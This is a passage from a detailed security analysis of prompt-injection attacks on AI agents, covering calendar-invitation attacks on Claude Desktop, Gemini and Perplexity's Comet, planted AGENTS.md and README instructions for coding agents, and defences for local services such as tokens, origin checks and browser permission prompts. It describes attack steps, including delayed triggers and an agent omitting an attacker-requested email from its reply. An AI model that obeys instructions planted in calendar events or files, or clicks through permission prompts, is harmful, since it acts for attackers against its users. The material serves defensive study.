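4. Claude has Desktop Commander carry out the two instructions.

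A build file lists the commands that turn source code into a program, and its author can include any command. The harmful code is therefore in the repository, and the calendar event contains only a plausible note about work.

LayerX looked for the most ordinary wording that would work, and used no hidden text or disguised commands. The ordinary wording makes such an event hard to filter out. It also makes Claude's reading of the request less absurd than LayerX suggests, because a developer might put the same note in their own calendar and want the agent to act on it. Only the author would differ, and an application could take that into account because a calendar event normally names its organiser.

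### The conditions, and the label "zero-click"

The security vendor Geordie AI points out that Claude Desktop can't run code in its default installation. An attack that uses a calendar invitation to run commands therefore requires the user to have added both the calendar and something that runs commands.

LayerX says the attack involves no confirmation prompt. Anthropic replies that this is true only if the user has allowed the tools to run without one. According to *Claude Desktop*, an unofficial guide, users can typically set an extension's tools to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". Both companies can be right, because someone who had already chosen "always allow" would see no prompt during the attack. LayerX doesn't report which setting it used.

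It also doesn't show how common the necessary set-up is. LayerX says more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions are affected, but not how many of those users had both a calendar connector and a command runner that acted without user approval. It calls the trigger reliable without giving the number of trials or naming the model.

"Zero-click" usually describes an attack that succeeds without any action by the victim, such as a message that takes over a phone on arrival. In LayerX's attack, the victim clicks on nothing harmful but does have to type a request. Nassi and colleagues' attacks on Google's Gemini assistant also began with a request, when the user asked about meetings or emails. They called these attacks "1/2-click" because the victim has to act, but most people check their meetings several times a day anyway.

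The request in LayerX's test is probably rarer than that, because it leaves Claude's task unspecified. LayerX doesn't report whether asking what was on the calendar would have triggered the commands. The attack would be truly zero-click against an agent that reads new events on a schedule and acts on them. Nassi and colleagues expect such attacks on applications that process incoming messages automatically, for example to summarise notifications.

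The label also affects the severity score. Roy Paz, principal security researcher at LayerX, gave the flaw the maximum of 10.0 under CVSS versions 3 and 4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. Version 3 allows a 10.0 only if the victim doesn't have to do anything. Counting the request as an action lowers the maximum to 9.6, which is still critical. Neither score reflects how many people have the vulnerable set-up.

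### LayerX's argument and Anthropic's reply

LayerX's case against the design runs roughly as follows:

1. A calendar can contain text from outsiders.
2. Claude decides by itself which tools to combine, and no fixed rule stops it from passing calendar text to a tool that runs commands.
3. That transfer is never legitimate unless the user has given explicit, informed consent at least once.
4. The user in the test gave no such consent.
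5. So the design is at fault, and Anthropic should change it.

Anthropic declined to fix the problem, telling LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model". In its written reply, Anthropic described Claude Desktop's connection to MCP servers as a local development tool that works within the user's own environment. A spokesperson added that the victim must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts", and advised the same caution as with any third-party software. According to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, Anthropic also said in the reply that users control which servers they enable and what those servers may do, so it regards their configuration and the computer's existing security controls as the security boundary.

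Set out in the same way, Anthropic's argument is:

1. Users choose which servers to install and what permissions to give them.
2. The attack works only on someone who has installed a command runner and let it act without asking.
3. So the user has already accepted the risk, and the product works as designed.

CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor outside analysts disputed the facts. The disagreement is about whether permission given in advance for each tool counts as the consent that LayerX demands.

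Two parts of Anthropic's reply are weak. Caution about third-party software mostly means asking whether its developer is honest and competent. Here, the calendar connector and the command runner could both have honest developers and no bugs, and the harm would come from someone who made neither. The description of a "local development tool" also fits poorly with Anthropic's stated reason for desktop extensions, which was that users shouldn't need developer tools. Anthropic still tells users on its help page that they can install local servers "as easily as browser extensions".

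LayerX's advice to avoid MCP connectors on any system where security matters also goes too far. A calendar connector on a computer with no tool for running commands could still leak the calendar, but it couldn't be used for the attack LayerX demonstrated.

Paz told Infosecurity Magazine that AI companies need a "shared responsibility" model, which would specify who secures each layer of a product. Cloud providers already publish such models. A model alone wouldn't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about which of them should be responsible for the combination of tools.

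### Does installing two extensions authorise every combination?

A complete ban on passing calendar text to the tool that creates folders would block harmless requests, such as a user asking an agent to make a folder named after Thursday's meeting. LayerX's third premise permits this transfer because the user consents to it by making the request.

In the folder example, the user chooses the action and the calendar supplies a name, whereas in LayerX's test the action itself came from a calendar event. "Take care of it" gave Claude permission to do something about the user's events, but few people would think it also let whoever sent an invitation choose and run a program.

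The user's earlier decisions don't fill the gap very well, because people install extensions one at a time. Someone with ten extensions has made ten decisions, but those extensions form 45 pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number installed. Geordie AI notes that one-click installation makes it easy to accumulate extensions without a security review, and that a marketplace may lead users to assume someone has checked them. Anthropic describes the tools in its directory as "Anthropic-reviewed", but reviewing the two extensions in LayerX's test separately would find nothing wrong with either.

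The order of installation also matters. Suppose someone sets a command runner to "always allow" while Claude reads only what they type. When they connect a calendar six months later, they may not remember the setting, but it now also covers commands that strangers suggest in invitations.

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports a similar problem in coding agents. After a developer approves a project folder, the agent loads changed configuration files from it without asking again. Mindgard argues that trust should depend on the content that will run, not on the folder. By the same reasoning, approving a command runner shouldn't also approve commands written later.

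Anthropic's case is stronger when the user understood what "always allow" meant. Someone who lets a program run any command without asking has accepted that the model will sometimes choose a bad one, and text from outsiders is a well-known cause of this. That answers the claim that every user of the extensions has a critical vulnerability. But it doesn't show that a single setting for each tool is an adequate way to get consent, when rules on data flow between tools or a prompt for the particular command could target the risky step itself.

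Some time after 18 June, Anthropic (2026) stopped letting people install local .mcpb and .dxt files in the version of Claude Desktop that companies run on third-party platforms. Organisations can also restrict their members to a list of approved extensions, although Anthropic warns that the list doesn't protect against someone altering an extension's files after installation. These controls limit which extensions people can install, but an organisation that approves both a calendar connector and a command runner still has the combination LayerX used.

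### The bugs that Anthropic did fix

Anthropic reacted differently when Koi Security reported flaws in three of Anthropic's own extensions in July 2025. The extensions, for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, had more than 350,000 downloads in total.

The extensions controlled other Mac applications through AppleScript, a scripting language built into macOS. To open a web page, for example, the Chrome extension put the address it had received from Claude between quotation marks in a line of AppleScript. It didn't check the address for other quotation marks, so an address that contained one could end the quoted text early, and the Mac would run the rest as code. AppleScript can start shell commands, so an attacker could use such an address to run any command available to the user's account.

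This is command injection. To exploit it, an attacker had to get a specially written address to the extension, and Koi describes doing this through a web page. The user asks Claude where to play paddle in Brooklyn, and one of the search results belongs to the attacker. The attacker's server detects that the visitor is Claude and returns a page with an instruction to open the address. Koi's proofs of concept ran a harmless command that created a file.

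Anthropic fixed the flaw by escaping the text, which means marking any quotation marks in it as ordinary characters. It released the complete fix in version 0.1.9 on 28 August 2025, and Koi confirmed the fix on 19 September. Koi published its report on 5 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection*.

Anthropic couldn't have answered Koi by pointing to the user's choices, because someone who installs an extension to open web pages hasn't chosen to let it run commands. A hostile page may still get Claude to open an unwanted address, but the repaired extension doesn't run any part of that address as a command.

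A third case is a less clear example. In July 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw it named PromptFiction in the special links that open Claude Desktop. Clicking one made the application load a prompt from the link and submit it at once, without showing the user the full text. Oasis Security found that, even on a default installation with no extensions, the prompt could make Claude upload an earlier conversation to the attacker's storage. With extensions that had access to the computer, the attack could also lead to code execution. Information Security Buzz reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2321, before the disclosure.

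| Case | How the attacker's text reached Claude | What allowed a command to run | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 2025 | In a web page Claude read | A bug in the extension's code | Fixed |
| LayerX, February 2026 | In a calendar event Claude read | An extension meant to run commands | Declined to fix |
| Oasis Security, July 2026 | In a link, submitted as the user's own message | An extension with access to the computer | Fixed |

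Judging by these cases, Anthropic takes responsibility when its code mishandles text or presents an outsider's prompt as the user's, but leaves users to manage the risk that the model will follow instructions in text from a tool. Engineers can fix the first two faults with a few lines of code, whereas no such fix exists for a model that follows the wrong text. That explains the difference in treatment, although users may lose files in either case.

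### Gemini and the invitation title

The best-documented experiments with calendar invitations predate the LayerX case by about a year. Nassi and colleagues, from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, attacked the web, phone and Google Assistant versions of Google's assistant, using only their own accounts.

Gemini had a protection that LayerX didn't face. A main model plans the work and calls smaller agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home appliances. The smaller agents can't start each other, so text in a calendar event couldn't directly make the calendar agent open a window. The researchers got around this with a delay:

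1. The attacker sends an invitation whose title imitates the marker at the end of the calendar data, followed by what look like new instructions.
2. The user asks Gemini about the week's events. The calendar agent returns the titles to the main model.
3. The title tells the main model to do nothing yet, and to act when the user says something like "thanks".
4. The user thanks Gemini, and the main model calls the home agent, which it is allowed to do.

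In this way they opened a window, switched on a boiler and turned on lights in a flat. On Android phones, they made Gemini open Zoom and stream the user's video, and open a web address that revealed the user's approximate location. They used two invitations together to send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

Nassi and colleagues count 14 scenarios in five classes and rate 73% of them as high to critical risk, though by their own tally it is ten of the 14, or 71%. One scenario, false information stored in Gemini's long-term memory, comes from earlier work. They describe another, a worm that spreads by email, as something attackers could build.

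The ratings combine impact with likelihood, the average of six factors scored from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The table applies the paper's definitions to a typical attack, and to the same attack after Google has adopted all the main defences the researchers propose.

| Factor | Without the defences | With the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
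| Expertise | 2 (a computing degree) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (at any time) | 3 (at any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| Action by the victim | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.2, "unlikely" |

The six factors don't include how often the attack works. The researchers recorded videos of their attacks but didn't publish success rates, so "very likely" means that an attack is easy to attempt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the Zoom attack depends on Gemini retrieving the event, which isn't guaranteed. The figures in the last column are estimates too, because nobody had tried to break the proposed defences in combination.

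The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google gave the work high priority and added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions. It then reran the original prompts and variations of them, and reported that the defences held. In its statement, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them on a working product.

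### Later calendar attacks

In January 2026, the security company Miggo showed that an event's description could get past Google's defences and make Gemini leak the user's private meetings. According to Malwarebytes' *Malicious Google Calendar invites could expose private data* (2026), the description contained instructions for Gemini to create a new event when asked about the day's meetings, and to write the details of all the meetings into it. In many companies, the attacker could then read the new event.

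The instruction needed no suspicious link and opened no application. Google runs a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but according to Dataconomy the wording looked too innocent to trigger it. Miggo's attack needed neither a cluster of processors nor imitation markers, which suggests that Nassi and colleagues overestimated the effort needed to attack a defended system, although Google may not have adopted everything they proposed. Information Security Buzz reports that Google confirmed Miggo's finding and has since mitigated the flaw.

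In March 2026, Zenity Labs used a calendar invitation to attack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that the attack began when the user asked Comet to handle the appointment. Comet could then steal local files or, if the user's 1Password vault was unlocked, take over the password account. As in LayerX's test, the user had delegated a task, and Comet mixed it up with the attacker's. Perplexity and 1Password both released fixes, but The Decoder notes that users have to turn some of them on.

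The agent's answer may not show the user everything it did. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) gives two examples in which an agent looks up the guests at an event and also sends an email that an attacker asked for. In one, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B reports the sent email at the start of its reply. In the other, the agent lists only the guests, so the user would have to check the sent folder or the log of tool calls to find out about the email.

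### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Researchers carried out all the calendar attacks above as tests. The invitations in Zorz's report are real, but the warnings are about attacks on people and aren't evidence that anyone has aimed such invitations at agents. The evidence of real attempts is better for email. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails meant to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

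In October 2026, Forever Security reported that its software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from a file called AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads an AGENTS.md file in the folder where it starts and treats it as guidance for the project. Developers normally use the file to describe how to build and test their code.

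Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* argues that a web page can plant a text file of instructions for a coding agent, because browsers let a page save a file to Downloads and choose its name. Operating systems stop a downloaded program from running until the user approves it, but a text file doesn't trigger that check. If someone later starts a coding agent in the Downloads folder, the agent reads the file and may follow it. The planted instructions told the agent to change its own configuration, which let the attacker run code or steal the agent's login token.

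The researchers built a page that planted the file. They then reproduced the attack on Codex, using the attacker's actual file and package in an isolated virtual machine. They also reproduced it on Claude Code.

This is good evidence that someone wrote a malicious instruction file and that it reached a customer's computer, but weaker evidence that it came from a web page. Nobody knew how the file had arrived, and the test shows only that a web page could have put it there. Another program, or a download inside an archive, could have done the same.

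NVIDIA had already demonstrated planting the file, using a malicious software library that wrote its own AGENTS.md when it detected Codex. Forever Security adds a sample from outside a laboratory and the use of the Downloads folder, where an attacker may not need existing access to the computer.

Forever Security's figures for how many people are exposed are unclear. It writes in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, and in another that half of the companies it measured had employees who run such agents at all. The second figure would cover many people who never start an agent in Downloads. Forever Security sells protection for AI agents, so its customers probably also use more of them than average.

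Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is doing what its makers intended. Anthropic defended its design similarly in response to LayerX. But the makers could change the design. Windows and macOS usually mark files downloaded by a browser, so a coding agent could check for that mark and ask the user before following such a file.

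That change would help only with files the agent is built to obey. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, attacked Claude Code and Codex while the agents were looking for security flaws and running on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Hacker News (2026) describes how the attack used README.md, the introductory file found in almost every software project. The file included a recommendation to run one of the project's scripts as a security check. When asked to test the project's security, the agent treated the script as part of the task and ran it without an approval prompt appearing.

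## Checking the caller, at the local service and in the browser

Checking incoming connections can't stop attacks like the README one, but it can stop many of the others. OpenClaw's gateway, MCP Inspector, Ollama and AutoGen Studio each accepted a caller it should have refused, and developers know several ways to refuse such callers.

Developers have long disagreed about whether the browser or the local service should check the caller. Proskuryakov (2018), in *Prevent websites from talking to loopback interface (127.0.0.1, localhost)*, proposed that WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, block every website from connecting to localhost. A web developer replied that a page should be free to contact a local program designed to accept the connection, and that DNS rebinding was a flaw in the local service. Proskuryakov answered that rebinding had probably persisted because people blamed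 the many services instead of fixing the one place all the traffic passes through.

Both had a point, because only a service's developers know which callers it should accept, while a browser maker can protect thousands of services whose developers never thought about this. Browsers have been adding their own check since late 2025, but it doesn't replace the service's.

### What a check at the service proves

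A long random token proves that the caller can read the file that holds it, or got it from someone who can. Requiring the token keeps out web pages, strangers connecting through a proxy and other users on the same computer, but not malware running under the user's own account. It works only while the token stays secret, as the flaw in OpenClaw's dashboard showed.

Clients should send the token in a header or in their first message, not in a cookie, because the browser may attach a cookie to a request that a hostile page has triggered. Browsers also don't separate cookies by port, so they send a cookie set by one service on localhost to every other service there.

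A local service can check a request's Origin header against a list of permitted origins, but the header reliably identifies which site's script sent the request only if the caller is a browser, since other programs can forge it. Browsers also omit the header from some cross-site GET requests, such as those for images, so a service shouldn't start a program or change a setting in response to a GET request.

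Developers can get even a simple origin check wrong. *Local Network Access Standard* (van Ieperen, 2026), a master's thesis at Radboud University, describes a flaw in ASUS's software for managing drivers. The software checked only that the origin contained the text "driverhub.asus.com", so an attacker could pass the check by putting that text at the start of a longer domain name. Further weaknesses then led to remote code execution. The service should have compared the whole origin, including the scheme and the port.

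Checking the Host header against a list of permitted values stops DNS rebinding but not a page that connects to 127.0.0.1 directly, because the header shows only which name the caller used to find the service.

Device pairing gives each client its own key, which the user approves once. The user can then remove a lost phone without having to replace a shared token on every other client. The protection depends on that approval, which OpenClaw's gateway once skipped even for a web page.

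Limiting guesses protects a password that a person chose, but it doesn't verify the caller. The limit has to include loopback connections, as ClawJacked showed. However, all local programs share the address 127.0.0.1, so a limit that counts failures by address would let a hostile page lock out the owner's tools. OpenClaw's fix avoids this by limiting only browser connections.

### Keeping commands on the server

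A service can also limit what a caller can do after getting past its checks. AutoGen Studio now does this by storing launch commands under random identifiers. Microsoft found that, before this fix, AutoGen Studio accepted Windows Calculator, an encoded PowerShell script or a Bash command as an "MCP server".

A fixed list of programs would be stricter, because the caller could start only what the owner has set up. But the list doesn't help if it includes a program that can run arbitrary commands, such as PowerShell or Bash.

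### Doing without a port

The simplest way to keep web pages out is to avoid opening a network port, as desktop extensions do when they use standard input and output. A program that needs to accept several clients can use a Unix domain socket on macOS or Linux, or a named pipe on Windows. Web pages cannot address either of these operating system channels, and the system can limit both to one user account.

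Browser extensions have a similar option called native messaging. A helper program's installer registers a file listing the extensions that may use the program. When one of those extensions connects, the browser starts the helper and passes messages over standard input and output. This moves the check into the extension, which must restrict which pages it accepts messages from. Claude's Chrome extension failed at this in ClaudeBleed by accepting messages from any script on a trusted site.

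OpenClaw couldn't move every connection to a socket, because its dashboard is a web page and its phone nodes connect over a network. Its command-line tool could use one, however, which would reduce the need for the gateway to give special treatment to connections from 127.0.0.1.

### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers that use HTTP to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections and, since the November 2025 revision, to answer an invalid one with the error "403 Forbidden". It recommends, but does not require, that a local server listen only on 127.0.0.1 and that servers authenticate every connection. The project's security guidance adds that a local server should preferably use standard input and output, or else require a token or use a channel with restricted access.

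In such specifications, a developer may depart from a recommendation for a good reason, so a local MCP server can comply even if it runs commands for any program on the machine without requiring a token.

The Origin requirement is useful against web pages. MCP clients send their messages in POST requests, and browsers put an Origin header on every POST, so a server that compares the header with a fixed list would reject both ordinary hostile pages and rebound ones. But the specification lets the developer decide which origins are valid. A developer who accepts any origin that matches the Host header would let a rebound page in, and the specification doesn't require a separate Host check. Clients outside the browser normally send no Origin header, so most servers have to accept requests without one.

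### Local Network Access

Local Network Access is a draft web standard under which the browser asks the user before a website connects to the user's own computer or network. MDN's *Local network access*, part of a reference site for web developers, sets out three address spaces:

- Loopback addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, lead to the same device.
- Local addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, lead to a device on the same network.
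- Public addresses lead to the same place from anywhere on the internet.

The browser asks the user for permission when a page from a public address tries to reach a local or loopback address, or when a page from the local network tries to reach loopback. It compares the address the page came from with the address the request is going to, so a misleading domain name doesn't affect the check. The draft also treats 0.0.0.0 as loopback.

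Requests in other directions don't need permission, so a page served from localhost can connect to another port on localhost without a prompt. Thompson (2025) explains in *Intent to Ship* that Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on, treats an HTML file opened from disk the same way. An attacker who persuades someone to open a downloaded HTML file could therefore avoid the prompt. The service's Origin list should still reject the connection, since a file on disk doesn't belong to any permitted site.

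The user's answer applies to one site, but it covers every service on the device, not just one port. Chrome originally had a single permission for both the device and the local network. Version 145 split it in two, according to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Before that, according to Okta's *Chrome device permissions*, a site trying to reach a program on the same computer triggered a request to "Look for and connect to any device on your local network". The request now reads "Access other apps and services on this device". This is more accurate, but the user can't tell from it that one of those services is an agent that can run commands.

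Only a page loaded over HTTPS can ask for permission. Chrome rejects local requests from unencrypted pages without showing a prompt. This rule prevents a stranger on the same Wi-Fi from inserting a script into someone else's unencrypted page and using that site's permission. Attackers can still ask for permission from their own sites, because anyone can get a certificate for a domain they own.

The HTTPS rule made it hard for sites to reach many local devices, because browsers normally block unencrypted requests from an encrypted page (mixed content) and many of these devices can't get a certificate that browsers trust. Browsers therefore lift this block once the user agrees, but only for requests they can recognise in advance as local. Chromium also gave sites that needed more time a temporary exemption from the HTTPS rule, which it later extended from version 146 to version 152.

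### Why it replaced Private Network Access

An earlier proposal, Private Network Access, left the decision to the local service. The browser would send a preflight request, and would send the real request only if the service replied with the right headers. Van Ieperen says this worked badly because local services had to opt in, which caused compatibility problems, and because an installed program cooperating with a website could send the headers and communicate with it anyway.

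The older design was better in one respect: whatever the user did, it would have kept websites out of a service whose developer had never heard of the design. Under Local Network Access, a user can open that service to websites with one click on Allow. Thompson reports that web developers had mixed feelings about the change, partly because the prompt was a new burden.

### Which browsers ask, and since when

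Google (2025) released the prompt for testing in Chrome 138 in June 2025. Thompson announced the full launch for version 141, then postponed it to 142 because of a bug that could break the sign-in pages of public Wi-Fi networks on Android. Chrome 142 came out in October 2025.

That version checked ordinary requests but not WebSockets, so it would not have affected either attack on OpenClaw's gateway. Chromium's developers planned to add WebSockets in version 144 but postponed this to 147, citing the holidays and companies' concerns. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) records the third approval on 18 March 2026 and lists version 147 as the target for desktop and Android. The developers had already turned the check on for half of Chrome's beta users, and they kept a way to turn it off remotely.

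Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* reports that Chrome 147, the stable version in April 2026, enforces the rule. Visualware makes network-testing software that the change affected. MDN's list of restricted connections now includes WebSockets too. A page attempting ClawJacked in an up-to-date Chrome would therefore have to get past a prompt that didn't exist when Luz published the attack.

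Edge, which is built on Chromium, began checking ordinary requests in version 143. Microsoft's guide for web developers, last updated on 9 March 2026, still listed WebSockets as a planned addition. Visualware writes that the change in version 147 applies to other Chromium-based browsers, which should include Edge. Desktop programs can also display web pages through WebView2, a component based on Edge. Microsoft's rollout plan for WebView2 said developers had to turn on the checks for testing.

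Firefox's progress was less orderly. Version 149 turned on the prompts for people using strict tracking protection, according to Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox*. The notes for version 150 announced them for everybody, but Mozilla removed the announcement after the release, according to LWN's *Firefox 150 released* (2026). A gradual rollout started with version 151, and Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) describe the restrictions as on by default for all users in version 153, released on 21 July.

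"All users" seems to have meant all desktop users. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, published nine days earlier, had said that Android support would come in later releases. WebSockets followed in version 154, which came out on 18 August according to MDN's *Firefox 154 release notes for developers*. CyberInsider reports that the released version asks before a public website opens a local WebSocket.

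Safari is further behind. On 21 July 2026, *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub* (Gower, 2026) described adding the standard's check to WebKit, with a substitute for the permission system that works only in tests. Safari users presumably had no prompt at that stage.

### What the Radboud tests found

Van Ieperen tested Chrome 144 and a development version of Firefox 149 and found that unusual ways of writing a local address didn't get around the prompt. These included 0.0.0.0, which had bypassed Private Network Access, and IPv6 addresses that stand for 127.0.0.1.

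The thesis concludes that the prompts are effective against classic DNS rebinding. It doesn't report a rebinding test, but the conclusion follows from how the check works. The attacker's page comes from a public address and the rebound request goes to loopback, so the browser has to prompt the user even though the domain name is the same. The page is usually unencrypted in this attack, so Chrome should refuse the request without prompting.

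Late in van Ieperen's work, another researcher reported a version of rebinding that avoids the prompt by opening a new window. The standard doesn't cover the main page of a window or tab, because users need to open their router's settings. The user might notice the new window, and van Ieperen hadn't verified that the attack works.

This exemption also allows blind requests, where the attacker can't read the reply. A hostile page could send the user's tab to a localhost address or submit a form there, and the browser would treat either as opening a page. The attack on MCP Inspector needed only one request and no reply, so a similarly insecure service could still be vulnerable in a browser that has the prompts.

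Browser extensions are exempt too. According to Microsoft's guide, an extension with the necessary permissions for a site can make local requests without a prompt, and the company had no plans to change this in Edge. Users therefore can't rely on Local Network Access to keep a malicious extension away from an agent's gateway.

### A website and an app working together

The prompts do less to stop a website from passing information to an installed app that is listening for it. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that Meta and the Russian technology company Yandex had tracked people this way on hundreds of millions of Android phones.

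Roughly a quarter of the top million websites used Meta's tracking script. The script sent a cookie to a port on the phone where the Facebook or Instagram app was listening, and the app forwarded it to Meta. Meta could then link a person's browsing to their identity in the app, even if they cleared their cookies or used private browsing. Yandex's script used a domain name that resolved to the phone itself, and its app waited several days after installation before it started listening. Both companies stopped soon after the disclosure, and the disclosure seems to have made browser makers act faster.

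Van Ieperen found that a website could still pass a message to an app without permission:

1. The attacker sets up a domain so that any name ending in it leads to 127.0.0.1.
2. A script on a web page puts an identifier at the start of such a name and requests an encrypted connection to it.
3. The browser connects to the app's port and sends the full name in readable form, as part of the first message for setting up encryption.
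4. The app copies the name and lets the set-up fail.

Chrome 144 treated this as a failed connection and never showed the prompt. The Firefox development version showed it, but sent the name even if the user refused. A name can have up to 253 characters, far more than an identifier needs. Van Ieperen recommends that browsers show the prompt as soon as the basic connection opens, before attempting encryption.

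The other half of the thesis was a crawl of 45,000 popular websites. One of them, an app store belonging to the Chinese company Tencent, made requests of this kind. Van Ieperen tried Tencent's store app on Android and found that it wasn't listening on the expected ports, so the purpose of the requests remains unknown.

For local agents, this is mainly a privacy problem. The message travels only one way, and a program that isn't written to detect it will discard it as a failed connection. A malicious desktop extension could receive commands this way, but it can already fetch them from the internet.

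### When nobody is there to answer the prompt

An agent often uses a headless browser, so no person sees the prompt. The result depends on how the developer has set up the browser. *Handle Chrome's Local Network Access permission prompt* (sam-yh) reported that the prompt stalled automated tests, including headless ones, until something dealt with it. In other set-ups the request fails as if the user had refused. Either result protects the local service.

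Automation tools let developers bypass the prompt so that their scripts don't stall. Playwright, a popular browser automation tool, has let scripts grant the permission in advance since version 1.56.1. Microsoft's guide explains how to do the same in Edge, and describes a launch option that makes the browser treat chosen local addresses as public.

These controls are reasonable for testing one's own website, but in an agent's browser they could remove the protection altogether. A developer whose agent needs a single internal site might grant the permission to every site, and any hostile page the agent opened later would have it too. An agent that reads only public websites does not need the permission, so its developer can use the same controls to refuse it permanently.

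The browser's version matters too. Playwright supplies its own copy of Chromium, and a release from late 2025 came with version 143, which doesn't check WebSockets. An agent still using that copy would get no prompt when a page made the kind of connection AutoJack relied on.

Some agents control a visible browser by moving the mouse and clicking. Such an agent might click Allow on a permission prompt to finish its task or to follow instructions on the page. The prompt is meant to record a person's decision, so developers would have to keep the agent from answering it.

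### Which check stops which attack

The table treats each check separately and assumes correct implementation. Stored launch commands, as in AutoGen Studio, only prevent an attacker from choosing which program to start. The limit on guesses shares a column with the token because it only protects a secret.

| Attack | Secret token, with a limit on guesses | Origin list | Host list | Device pairing approved by the user | Stored launch commands | Socket or native messaging | Browser prompt |
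|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind cross-site request | Yes: the page lacks the token | Mostly: some GET requests have no Origin | No: the Host is a local name | Yes: the page has no approved key | Yes: the page can't read the identifier | Yes: there is no port | Partly: opening a page needs no permission |
| WebSocket hijacking | Yes: the page lacks the token | Yes: the browser names the site | No: the Host is a local name | Yes: the page has no approved key | Yes: the page has no identifier | Yes: there is no port | Yes, if the browser covers WebSockets and the user refuses |
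| DNS rebinding | Yes: the page lacks the token | Mostly: some GET requests have no Origin | Yes: the Host is the attacker's domain | Yes: the page has no approved key | No: the page can store a command and read its identifier | Yes: there is no port | Mostly: a new window may avoid it |
| Hostile page in an agent's own browser | Yes: the page lacks the token | Probably: the browser should name the site, despite Microsoft's account of AutoJack | Only if the page uses rebinding | Yes: the page has no approved key | Yes: the page can't read the identifier | Yes: there is no port | Depends on the developer's settings |
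| Injected content | No: the agent has the token | No: the agent is a permitted caller | No: the agent uses a local name | No: the agent is already paired | Only if the agent can't add commands | No: the agent may use the channel | No: no web page connects |

A secret token works well against every attack that comes from a web page, whichever browser the victim uses. If a local service can have only one of these checks, it should be the token. The header lists take little work to add, and they still help if the token leaks. Injected content gets past nearly all of these checks because the request comes from the program they are meant to admit.

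### Do the prompts break sites and teach people to click Allow?

Developers raised the first half of this objection in the WebKit debate of 2018. One described a shop's payment page that must contact a card terminal through a program on the same computer. He or she argued that if attacks on localhost were credible, Chrome and Firefox users would already be under attack "left and right". The following year, after the Zoom flaw became public, a WebKit developer asked in reply whether Zoom was one of the legitimate uses.

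Some legitimate products do need the browser to reach a local service. Dynamsoft's *Error message* explains that the company's document-scanning product can't reach its own local service if the user clicks Block. Okta's sign-in product has the same need, and Okta tells users to select Allow. Beyond Identity's *Managing the Chrome v141 local network access prompt* gives the same instruction and adds that users only have to do this once per device.

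Few pages seem to be affected. According to Chromium's figures, about 0.1% of page loads open a WebSocket to a local or loopback address. Someone who loads 100 pages a day would load such a page every ten days on average, and would see a prompt less often than that because the browser remembers the answer for each site. Thompson estimated that at most 0.004% of page loads would make ordinary local requests that fail because of the mixed-content rule. Chrome Platform Status, Google's list of upcoming browser features, includes an option that would help sites with the same problem on WebSockets.

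The prompts aren't spread evenly, though. In the crawl, Van Ieperen traced most local requests to bot-detection scripts, developer mistakes, and sites contacting their own installed software. Bot-detection scripts on a dozen sites, including those of the engineering society IEEE and several mobile operators, tried port 8888. Another site tried 14 ports, among them 3000, 8000 and 9222.

Chrome shows the prompt only if something answers at the address, so most visitors to these sites never see it. People who run development servers and AI tools are much more likely to have a program listening on one of those ports. They would get permission requests from respectable websites for no apparent reason, and they have the most to lose from granting one by mistake.

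The sites weren't helping users decide whether to grant the permission. Microsoft's guide suggests that a site check the permission's state and explain its request before making it. None of the 45,000 websites in the crawl checked the state. The crawl used a list of sites from December 2025, about two months after Chrome launched the permission, so some may have improved since.

We don't know whether people now click Allow out of habit. Van Ieperen considers this a serious risk, especially for less technical users, but didn't study users. Chromium's counters record connections but not how users answer the prompt.

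Even so, the habit would do limited harm. Before the prompts, Chrome and Firefox let websites contact localhost without the user's permission, so a person who always clicks Allow is about as exposed as they were in 2024, and anyone who refuses even some of the time is better off. The real danger would be that a developer drops the service's own token because the browser now shows a prompt.

The permission is also too broad. Someone who lets a media website find the Plex server on their computer lets that site contact an agent's gateway too. Any outside script that the site loads into its page gets the same access, but according to MDN, embedded frames from other sites get it only if the page passes the permission on. Browser makers could reduce this risk by tying the permission to a port and showing the name of the program using that port.

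Companies can avoid most of the permission prompts. Chrome and Edge let administrators approve particular sites in advance and block others, so an employer could allow its sign-in page and refuse everything else. Administrators can also allow all sites, which restores the old behaviour.

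## Permission scoping and approval prompts

Caller checks don't stop a hostile invitation from misleading an agent, but a developer can still limit what the agent may do or have a person approve each action.

### Least privilege and ambient authority

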